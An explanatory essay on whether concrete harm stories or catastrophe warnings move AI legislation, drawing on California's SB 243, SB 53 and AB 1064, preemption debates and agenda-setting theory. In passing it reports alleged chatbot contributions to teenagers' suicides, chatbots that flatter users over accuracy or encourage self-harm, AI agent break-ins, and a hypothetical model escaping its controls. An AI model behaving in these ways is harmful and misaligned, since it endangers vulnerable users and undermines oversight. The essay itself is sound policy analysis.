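# Concrete Harm Stories and Catastrophe Warnings as Drivers of AI Legislation

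## Harm stories, catastrophe warnings and the laws at issue

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of legislation after 2023, especially in the American states. Advocates of regulation have made two kinds of argument to lawmakers. A concrete harm story is an account of harm that AI has already done to an identifiable person or in an identifiable event, such as a schoolgirl whose classmates made a fake nude picture of her. A catastrophe warning is a claim that future AI could cause mass harm or human extinction. Advocates disagree about which kind of argument produces laws, and about whether passing a law with the help of a harm story makes it easier or harder to pass rules against catastrophe.

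### The warning of May 2023 and the incidents

The best-known catastrophe warning is a single sentence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Representative Ted Lieu, a sitting member of Congress.

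The signatories did not ask for any particular law. The centre wanted to "open up discussion" and to let experts see how many of their colleagues shared the worry. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, described the goal as moving extinction into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public and expect to be heard. The statement did not identify a victim, a culprit or a remedy, so a legislator who agreed with it would still have had to work out whom to regulate and what to forbid. Some readers also doubted the motive. The statement came two months after an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a pause in AI development. In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times questioned whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

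In the press release, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" and wanted governments to confront the risk of extinction as well.

The harm stories are of three kinds. People have used AI tools to make sexual images of real women and girls without their consent. Others have faked the faces or voices of politicians, as in the January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. And parents, including those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, have sued chatbot companies after the deaths of teenagers who had spent long hours with the companies' products. The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, and legal scholars Justin Curl and Alan Rozenshtein point out in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) that psychological harm is hard to attribute to a chatbot because many things affect a person's state of mind. They add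 that the companies often hold the only data that could settle the matter.

### Harm-specific laws and frontier rules

A harm-specific law targets one use of AI or one kind of injury. Many such laws concern deepfakes, which are synthetic images, recordings or videos that show real people doing or saying things they did not. Curl and Rozenshtein report that by early 2026 nearly every state had prohibited sexual deepfakes made without consent, and more than half had banned deceptive AI-generated campaign material or required a disclaimer on it. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms, once notified, to remove intimate images published without consent.

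Chatbots are the other main target. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI built or used as a friend, partner or confidant. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines the term to cover systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it could cover a general assistant that its maker never sold as a companion.

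The requirements of SB 243 closely follow the injury that prompted it. A chatbot operator must have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must refer those users to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

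Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers usually identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build them. The common threshold is 10^26 operations. Frontier rules place duties on the developers of such models. The leading example is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, it requires developers to produce safety frameworks, report incidents, set up internal governance and protect whistleblowers. Other proposals add outside audits. SB 53 addresses much larger harms than SB 243 does. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

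Some legislation, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, fits neither description. The act placed duties on developers and on the businesses that use their systems, but it dealt with discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Other bills, such as Utah's HB 286, fit both. That bill, which the legislature considered in 2026, would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, and also a child protection plan if minors could be expected to use their chatbots.

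The narrow laws are far more numerous. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a count by the NYU Center on Tech Policy, which found that forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated sexual imagery and seventeen on political advertising. Much of the remaining legislation did not regulate anyone, with sixteen states creating bodies to study AI and fifteen funding research. Only Colorado passed a broad law with significant requirements for developers. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on extreme risks from the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

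Curl and Rozenshtein report that states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. A technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 introduced and 131 enacted, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The totals depend on what counts as an AI bill, but both imply that about 12 percent became law. Most bills fail, whether or not harm to a particular victim prompted them.

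### How a bill becomes law

A state bill has to pass both chambers of the legislature, except in Nebraska, which has only one. It goes first to a committee, and many bills die there without a vote of the full chamber. If both chambers approve the same text, the governor can sign or veto it. The legislature can override a veto, in most states only with a supermajority.

SB 243 became law in less than nine months. Senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced it on 30 January 2025. According to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), the Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 33 to 3. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October. Utah's HB 286 also had early support, clearing a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it considered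 the bill "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) covers the bill from the perspective of its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia.

The timing of an incident can affect how quickly a law follows as much as the force of the story does, so any comparison of speed has to account for legislative calendars. The Texas legislature, for example, meets in regular session only every second year, so a response to an incident just after it adjourns may take more than eighteen months unless the governor calls a special session.

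Congress works in a similar way, but a bill can stall at more points. The House and the Senate must pass identical text, the president signs or vetoes it, and two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. The Senate is the harder chamber because ending debate on a contested bill takes 60 of its 100 members. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so an AI bill that all of them supported would still need four Republican votes to end debate.

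Senate leaders can avoid this process by asking for unanimous consent. If no senator objects, the bill passes at once without a roll call. Otherwise, it must compete for scarce floor time. The procedure suits bills that nobody wants to oppose in public, which matters for legislation on sexual deepfakes. Congress can also add a small measure to a large bill it has to pass, such as the annual defence bill.

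### Preemption

Federal law can also override state law, which is called preemption. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause allows this by making federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes express preemption, where a statute explicitly overrides state law, from implied preemption, where judges infer it. Judges may infer it because federal regulation already fills the field, because nobody could obey both laws, or because the state law obstructs a federal purpose. Congress can protect chosen kinds of state law with a savings clause. In the AI debate this is usually called a carve-out, and it usually concerns child safety.

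How much state law survives depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor overrides only weaker state laws. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, gives the Clean Water Act as its example, since states may set tougher pollution standards than the federal ones. A ceiling overrides stricter state laws as well.

Congress has not yet preempted state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. But an executive order is not a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that the president has no power to preempt state laws, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

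The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, though states could still protect minors. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would replace the ban with federal minimum standards that states could exceed. Obernolte has not signed on, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him.

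The original text would have preserved many harm-specific state laws and overridden new state frontier AI rules. Some opponents of broad preemption would divide authority in much the same way. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, at a panel on 1 December 2026, Fiefia wanted states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state borders.

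### What "driven by an incident" could mean

Journalists and advocates often write that an incident led to a law. The phrase can mean four things, and they call for different evidence.

The event may have led legislators to take up a problem they had been ignoring. If so, the bill must come after the event, and the claim is stronger if there were no earlier attempts or they failed. The event may instead have sped up a bill already on file, in which case a stalled bill should start to move. If it changed the bill's content, the versions before and after should differ in ways that match the facts of the case. Or it may only have supplied a name, which proves little. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, for example, protects artists against AI imitations of their voices, but its name recalls a singer who died in 1977.

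SB 243 shows why the distinction is needed. Its authors filed it three months after Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI and seven months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. The Raine case therefore cannot have put chatbots on the authors' agenda, though it could have hurried the final votes. An amended text from March 2025 already carried the title "Companion chatbots" instead of "Chatbots", so the Raine lawsuit did not cause that narrowing either.

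A stricter test behind all four is whether the law would have passed at about the same time if the event had never happened. That can't be observed directly, but states that passed the same law without a local victim come close to a comparison group.

### Five views

Five views of how incidents relate to AI laws recur in the debate. Only the third and fourth below conflict, and even they could each be true in different states.

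- Incidents make laws. A victim whom the public can picture moves legislators in a way that a forecast does not. Lawyers at the firm ZwillGen connect the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide with an emerging agreement between the parties to regulate chatbots that children can use. There are older cases: Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958 after a series of fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recall.
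- Narrow bills pass because few people oppose them. A ban on sexual deepfakes costs the large developers little, whereas a frontier bill falls on a handful of rich companies that can afford to fight it. The 2024 count fits this view and the previous one equally well. Narrow bills that pass without a victim, and broad bills that fail in spite of one, would help to separate them.
- Harm laws lead to frontier rules. Legislators who have written a chatbot law have learned the subject, met the advocates and found that voters approve, and they go on to harder questions. Utah's HB 286, with both kinds of duty in one text, is the sort of bill this view predicts, although it failed.
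- Harm laws replace frontier rules. Time and attention are short, and a legislature that has protected children from chatbots can tell voters that it has dealt with AI. Companies may also accept a carve-out for child safety as the price of preempting everything else, and the first version of the FRONTIER Act shows what such a trade could look like on paper.
- Incident-driven laws are badly made. Legislators who write in haste and anger forbid too much. Federal courts have blocked election-deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because their breadth could chill parody and satire, as Curl and Rozenshtein note. Haste may not be the cause, though: the First Amendment protects political speech so strongly that a carefully drafted ban might have lost as well.

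## The view that incidents make laws

The case for this view begins with scarce attention. Legislators could take up any of hundreds of problems in a session but deal seriously with only a few, and an incident can lift one problem above the rest. It gives a bill's sponsor a person to name at the hearing, a wrong to describe in the text and a reason to act this year instead of next. Opponents have to explain to a grieving parent why the law should stay as it is. A warning about future systems gives a sponsor none of these advantages, however well founded it is.

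American law outside AI offers examples. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill law for years when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) credits the spill with breaking the deadlock, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 with changing aviation security around the world.

Most of the theory behind this view comes from two political scientists. Thomas Birkland, of North Carolina State University, studies the events themselves. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), asked what other conditions must be in place for an event to lead to a law.

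### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy. He used it loosely to cover crises and disasters, symbols that catch on, and even policymakers' personal experiences. One of his examples of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper he calls a work in progress, Birkland (2019) argues that only disasters are really events, because only they happen at a definite time and place.

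His own definition, from *After Disaster* (1997), has five conditions. The event is sudden and relatively rare, and people can reasonably see it as harmful or as revealing the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously". The table applies these conditions to three cases from the AI debate.

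| Birkland's condition | Biden robocall (January 2024) | Death of Sewell Setzer | Extinction statement (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | The death was, but the alleged harm was gradual | As news, yes, though nothing had happened |
| Relatively rare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful, or revealing possible harm | Revealed possible harm | Yes, though the chatbot's part in it is an allegation | Predicted harm |
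| Concentrated on a place or community | New Hampshire voters | Teenagers who use chatbots, and their families | No, it concerned everyone |
| Known to policymakers and public together | Yes | Only once his mother sued | Yes |

The robocall meets every condition. Officials and voters heard about it at about the same time, and nobody needed technical knowledge to see how more such calls could affect a close election.

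The extinction statement does not meet Birkland's criteria of harm and concentration. His definition covers danger as well as damage, but an event has to reveal the danger. The signatories warned in May 2023 of a risk that no event had yet revealed and that fell on no particular group. An accident or a near miss with a frontier system could qualify, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 come much closer to the definition than the statement did.

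Deaths after long chatbot use fit Birkland's definition less neatly than oil spills do. He excludes events that one side can schedule for advantage, such as a protest rally. No party to the argument chooses when a tanker runs aground. A lawsuit over a real death falls somewhere between a rally and an oil spill, because families and their lawyers decide when to file. Setzer's death became national news only months later, when his mother sued Character.AI.

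Sexual deepfakes do not fit well with the condition that focusing events are rare. Kingdon contrasted air crashes with road accidents. Flying is safer, but a crash kills many people in one place on one day, while road deaths are scattered, so aviation is more prone to focusing events. A fake image of one pupil is more like a road accident, while a case in which classmates target many girls at one school is more like a crash. Birkland adds that events may stop focusing attention once they become frequent, so the tenth school scandal may matter less than the first. Kingdon saw an opposite effect over short periods, when one event can look like a fluke but two close together look like a trend. The Setzer and Raine lawsuits, which came ten months apart, may be an example.

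Some AI harms may develop too slowly for this theory to apply. DeLeo and colleagues, Birkland among them, asked whether COVID-19 was a focusing event. They counted how often the *New York Times* and the Congressional Record mentioned five infectious diseases between 1995 and 2020 and modelled the counts against the number of cases. The pandemic had a profound effect on both agendas, but they concluded that it fell outside the classic definition because experts had expected it, it struck everywhere and it unfolded over months. They argue that public health problems usually reach policymakers through indicators, meaning worsening statistics. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, published in 2026, instead treats COVID-19 as a prime example of a focusing event. If DeLeo and colleagues are right, a series of surveys on how many teenagers confide in chatbots could bring the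 subject before a legislature even if no one had died.

### Streams, windows and entrepreneurs

Kingdon wanted to know why the attention an event brings so seldom turns into law. He started from the "garbage can" model that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), they suggested that problems, solutions, participants and chances to decide often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon's multiple streams framework therefore describes three processes that run side by side, each at its own pace, instead of a sequence in which a politician spots a problem, officials work out options and the politician picks the best one.

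The problem stream consists of the conditions that policymakers have come to see as needing action. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that problems do not get attention in proportion to their importance. Advocates win attention with persuasive stories, often through simple emotional appeals or by assigning blame. Even a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a worry that, in Kingdon's words, was "already in the back of people's minds".

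The policy stream consists of proposals. Researchers, legislative staff and interest groups circulate drafts, then criticise and trim them for years, often with no particular crisis in mind. Kingdon called this "softening". A proposal survives if specialists think it will work, if it fits their values, if its cost is tolerable, if the public will accept it, and if elected officials are reasonably likely to be receptive.

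The politics stream is the willingness of officeholders to act. It depends on the national mood, feedback from parties and interest groups, and who won the last election.

A policy window opens when all three can be joined. Kingdon thought most windows close unused, because attention moves on before anyone can draft a serious proposal from scratch. The people who succeed are policy entrepreneurs, meaning legislators, lobbyists, campaigners or officials who have spent time and reputation on a proposal and wait for a suitable problem to appear. Birkland's example is the USA Patriot Act of 2001, which Congress passed within weeks of the September attacks, long before any commission had studied their causes. Conservatives had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years.

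### A deepfake bill and an extinction warning

Suppose pupils at a high school circulate fake nude pictures of female classmates, and the girls' parents discover that no state law clearly forbids it. The event fills the problem stream at once because it has victims, a wrongdoer and a place. It also reinforces a concern legislators already had about people publishing real intimate pictures without consent.

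The policy stream already contains a proposal before the event. Most states had laws against sharing real intimate images, and a drafter can extend such a law to images made or altered with software. The proposal easily passes Kingdon's tests because prosecutors know how to use the existing law, the cost to the state is small, and few people would defend the conduct.

In the politics stream, both parties want to be seen supporting the protection of children, and no large company has much reason to fight it. A representative who has the amended statute ready needs only a hearing date. If the legislature is in session, the window can open and close within a few months and still produce a law.

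In the case of the May 2023 warning, the problem stream contained only a prediction, and the policy stream was weaker still. People who accepted the warning disagreed about whether governments should license developers, require outside audits, cap training compute or pause development, and nobody could show that any of these measures would prevent the catastrophe. Only the politics stream was partly open, because chief executives of the leading companies had signed the warning.

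Drawing on Kingdon, Cairney and Zahariadis conclude that sustained attention to a problem may depend on policymakers knowing that a solution already exists. By that reasoning, the lack of an agreed remedy in 2023 was as serious a problem for the warning as the lack of a victim. The later history of frontier bills in California is consistent with this. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53, a shorter bill that asked less of developers and that Kingdon would have recognised as a product of softening. It passed without an identified victim, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that incidents are the only route to a law.

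The contrast between the two cases applies two general theories that few scholars have tested on AI statutes. Scholars have used Kingdon's framework widely in other fields. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, but that period ended before generative AI reached legislatures. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) applies the framework to generative AI and treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event. However, the paper is about the influence of large companies, and a product launch that injures nobody would not count as a focusing event under Birkland's narrower definition.

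Two surveys of local US officials offer indirect evidence about the politics stream. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. Among Republicans it rose from 43 to 68 percent, and among Democrats from 75 to 84 percent. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

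ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and the deepfake robocall and the chatbot lawsuits came after both. These officials' attitudes had therefore shifted considerably before the best-known harm stories existed. Hatz and colleagues cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from other influences, and the extinction statement came out during the second survey. The researchers also questioned local officials, who do not vote on state AI laws. Still, the result counts against a strong version of the incident view, in which legislators ignore AI until somebody is hurt.

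### How much one victim moves people

Advocates often explain the power of a harm story by the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to one known person than to a larger number of people described by statistics. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports the best-known experiments on the effect. Participants received five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated questionnaire, then read a charity's appeal, to which they could give any part of the money. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger, others read figures about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa, and a third group read both.

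People who read only about Rokia gave $2.38 on average. Those who read only the figures gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Adding the statistics reduced what people gave to the girl, even though they made the need look greater. In another experiment, participants who learned about the effect before being asked for money gave less to the single child but no more to the statistical victims. If legislators responded the same way, a witness who followed one child's case with forecasts of mass harm could make the case less moving without making the forecasts more persuasive.

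Later research has found a much smaller effect. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means that identification accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's responses. The effect was clearer in some conditions, such as when the appeal showed a photograph of a single child in poverty.

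Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and rethinking the identifiable victim effect*, reanalysed those 41 studies and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They then repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about a thousand participants, having registered their plan in advance, and found that identifying the victim made no detectable difference. Their participants made hypothetical donations, so the replication does not settle what happens when people give real money, as they did in 2007. But together with the small average effect in the meta-analysis, it makes a large general effect unlikely.

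This evidence bears only partly on legislators. Participants in such experiments decide alone, in a few minutes, about a few dollars. Legislators vote in public on rules that other people will pay for, after months of contact with staff, lobbyists and constituents. Those months could erase a first emotional response or strengthen it, because a mother may testify in committee and then call the members' offices, whereas participants only read a paragraph about a stranger.

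An incident can also lead to a law without any legislator feeling special sympathy for the victims. Birkland argues that journalists prominently feature events with vivid images and sympathetic victims because such events fit their idea of news. Legislators then learn from the coverage what voters are likely to ask about. The failure to replicate the donation experiments weakens the psychological explanation of how harm stories influence legislation, but it mostly doesn't affect the explanation based on news coverage.

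In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) studied a more relevant population, state legislators. They worked with an AI policy organisation to send legislators emails about AI containing either a story or expert information, and measured how often recipients engaged with the material, such as by opening a link. Stories did about as well as expert information. This is good evidence that stories get through to legislators' offices, but it does not show that stories outperform expertise or that they influence votes.

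### Objections

The most serious objection is that this view relies on hindsight. Birkland calls his own theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains the past but does not forecast, since nobody can tell how focal an event was until its effects appear. He therefore speaks of "potential" focusing events. In his research he looked for effects over the following two years, though he concedes that some fade much sooner and others take longer. An advocate who starts with a successful law and looks for an earlier incident to name as its cause will nearly always find one. The remedy is to list incidents by fixed criteria first, including those that led to no law, and then look for laws.

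Most incidents lead to no legislation. DeLeo and colleagues report that single events tend not to create opportunities for policy change, and that legislatures respond instead to accumulated experience, sometimes that of neighbouring jurisdictions. School shootings get a great deal of attention but seldom change the law. Each side promotes its own account of the cause, and defenders of the existing law can wait until the pressure to act has passed. Birkland describes how the National Rifle Association and its allies call it wrong to exploit a tragedy for political gain. AI companies could make the same argument after a teenager's death.

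When a law does follow an incident, it may address what the legislature can regulate rather than the cause. After the Columbine shootings of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security, which were among the few tools it could realistically use. Birkland now expects the range of proposals to widen just after an event and shrink later, as people recognise what is unconstitutional, too expensive or politically hopeless. He once thought that an event clarified the cause of a problem and narrowed the options. An AI harm story can likewise put an issue on the agenda without determining what the bill contains.

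People also credit events with trends that were already under way. Birkland cites Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's finding that the American nuclear industry's political protection had collapsed by 1974 and that the civilian nuclear option was by then effectively dead. Many people still believe that the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 ended the industry's growth.

The same accident gives reason to doubt that a near miss would lead to frontier AI rules. It did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, so the nuclear industry could present it as proof that layered safeguards worked. The oil industry could not do this after the Exxon Valdez spill, when the news showed photographs of oiled birds, and its representatives tried to talk about oil spills in general. A developer whose model escaped its controls and was then caught could argue, as the nuclear industry did,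 that its safeguards had worked.

Defenders of the incident view can accept much of this. Kingdon wrote that focusing events need to be accompanied by an existing concern and a ready proposal. Defenders can still defend the claim that a ready bill with an event behind it passes sooner, and more often, than a similar bill without one. Warnings may also contribute. DeLeo and colleagues note that after a sudden disaster, those responsible can blame chance and say that nobody could have foreseen it. Developers whose chief executives signed a warning in 2023 would find that excuse harder to use.

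### Predictions that separate this view from its rivals

Stated in that form, the view makes several predictions that the legislative record can contradict.

- A bill that someone filed before an incident, and that had stalled, should move after it with its text largely unchanged. If few people oppose narrow bills and that is why they pass, an unopposed bill should not have stalled in the first place, and a bill that moves only after an amendment satisfies its critics supports the same explanation. SB 243 is a poor test, because its authors filed it after the Setzer lawsuit and its final votes fell in the last days of the legislative session, when California passes many of its bills anyway.
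- An incident should help even a bill that organised companies oppose. The rival explanation predicts that such a bill will fail with a victim behind it almost as often as without one.
- Timing within the legislative calendar should matter. Suppose that an incident draws national coverage in January. States whose legislatures are sitting should act on it more often than states that next meet a year later, even though the second group has had longer to draft. If both groups end up with the same laws at the same rate, fading attention is not an important part of the story.
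- States should rarely legislate before the kind of event that supposedly drives the law. On election deepfakes the record is already mixed, because Hatz and colleagues count three states that passed laws on AI and deepfakes in political advertising in 2023, before the Biden robocall.
- A frontier incident that meets Birkland's conditions should produce frontier rules, provided that a drafted proposal is waiting. If such incidents come and the rules do not, the cause lies in opposition or in the difficulty of the remedy, and the lack of a victim was never the main obstacle.

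Comparing the state where an incident happened with a state that had no local victim can understate the incident's effect, because a scandal in New Jersey can also be news in Ohio and may prompt legislation there. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing states by how heavily their own newspapers covered the incident, and by checking which victims sponsors named at hearings.

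## The view that narrow bills pass because few oppose them

On this view, a bill's fate depends mainly on how much it would cost the companies it regulates. Most AI bills fail, and a well-funded opponent has several chances to stop one. A ban on faking nude pictures of classmates costs a large AI developer almost nothing, so its lobbyists leave the bill alone or even support it. A victim's story may explain why a legislature acted this year instead of next, but it would not have saved a bill that threatened a rich company's main business.

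Most chatbot laws are modest, which fits this account well. Parents allege that chatbots contributed to their children's deaths. If legislators had acted only on the seriousness of that allegation, they might have kept the products away from children until the makers had shown them to be safe. Instead, most states that acted have required reminders that the chatbot is not human, referrals to crisis services and limits on sexual content, all of which a company can add to a product it already sells.

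### Wilson's scheme of costs and benefits

The theory behind this view comes from James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist who sent students in the late 1970s to study how government agencies set and enforced their rules. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he wanted to test economic theories of regulation that he thought misguided, chiefly "capture" theory, which holds that industries come to control the agencies that regulate them. He explained his alternative most fully in the last chapter of the resulting 1980 book.

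Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics by whether the costs of a proposed policy would fall on a few people or on many, and whether its benefits would go to a few or to many. Most of the examples below come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a teaching handout.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as over telecommunications | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must rouse the public against an organised opponent, as in closing a tax loophole |
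| Costs fall on many | Client politics: the beneficiaries lobby and hardly anyone else notices, as with river and harbour works | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise, so general popularity matters most, as with public pensions |

A small group usually has the advantage because each member has more at stake. OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics*, from an economics textbook, gives the example of a pollution rule that costs ten companies $8 million each and is worth $10 to every American. The total benefit, about $3.4 billion, is more than forty times the cost, but a company will work much harder to avoid losing $8 million than a citizen will to gain $10. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson and notes that it implies lawmakers will systematically neglect people who want clean air.

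Congress nonetheless passed strong clean-air laws in the 1970s. Wilson argued that a skilled entrepreneur can use a scandal or crisis to stir up public feeling and put opponents on the defensive. In his scheme, incidents therefore matter most when a bill would impose heavy costs on a few companies, and legislatures hardly need them when nobody powerful objects.

### Deepfake, chatbot and frontier bills in the scheme

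A law against sexual deepfakes burdens the people who make the images and the operators of "nudify" sites, which produce them on request. These operators are few, but they have no trade association that would willingly testify for them. In Wilson's terms this is entrepreneurial politics without the usual organized opposition. California's AB 621 of 2025 extended civil liability to those who knowingly help to make or distribute such images. Its supporters included associations of district attorneys, police chiefs and civil prosecutors, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Governor Newsom Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation*. Laws against the software, such as Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, can put more of the burden on companies.

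Chatbot bills also benefit many families at the expense of a few companies, but these companies are rich and organised. How hard they fight depends on the bill. Showing a reminder every three hours costs companies little, whereas shutting out everyone under 18 could remove a large share of a company's users. Wilson's categories are based on who bears the costs, not how large those costs are, so two chatbot bills can fall into the same category and meet very different resistance.

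Frontier rules are the hardest to pass because a handful of developers bear the cost, while the benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, is spread over everyone and impossible to see. When California considered SB 1047 in 2024, Meta and Google said the bill was based on a misunderstanding of the industry and would hamper the state's AI market, according to the Associated Press' *California advances unique safety regulations for AI companies despite tech firm opposition* (2024).

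Companies' objections also depend on what the law already requires of them. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, calls Wilson's approach "marginalist" because it classifies changes in policy by how they shift costs and benefits. Once California and New York had adopted frontier laws, a similar law in a third state added less to a developer's costs. According to the startup advocacy group Engine, in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI endorsed the bill that Illinois passed in 2026 after opposing similar bills earlier. The Illinois law still gave developers a new obligation, outside audits from 2028.

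### Two California bills on the same day

A deepfake ban and a frontier bill differ in both their victims and their costs, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. A better comparison would hold the victims constant. California came close to providing one on 13 October 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act. Both bills had drawn support from the same accounts of teenagers who died after long chatbot use. Wolffe reported in the Sacramento Bee article *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that Adam Raine's parents were among those who had urged Newsom to approve AB 1064.

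SB 243 lets companies offer companion chatbots to minors if they meet certain conditions, chiefly the crisis protocol, the reminders and the measures against sexual content. According to *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025), AB 1064 would have barred them from doing so unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. This standard is hard for a language model to meet because its developer cannot predict everything it will write. The bill would also have restricted chatbots that put agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy.

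AB 1064 was already narrower when it reached Newsom. The original version would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots, social scoring and some facial recognition for children, and required developers to classify their systems by potential harm, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

The bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups. In a letter requesting a veto on behalf of five organisations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) argued that the definition of a companion chatbot might cover nearly all chatbots. It also argued that barring 16- and 17-year-olds violated the First Amendment, citing the 2011 Supreme Court decision that struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and it objected to letting private individuals sue. The letter's worst-case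 estimate, that the state would lose $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in tax, is not credible as a forecast because it assumes that a bill about companion chatbots for children would deprive California of most of AI's expected contribution to economic growth.

In his veto message, Newsom endorsed the bill's aim but warned that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He added that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, points out that these reasons echoed the trade groups' criticism.

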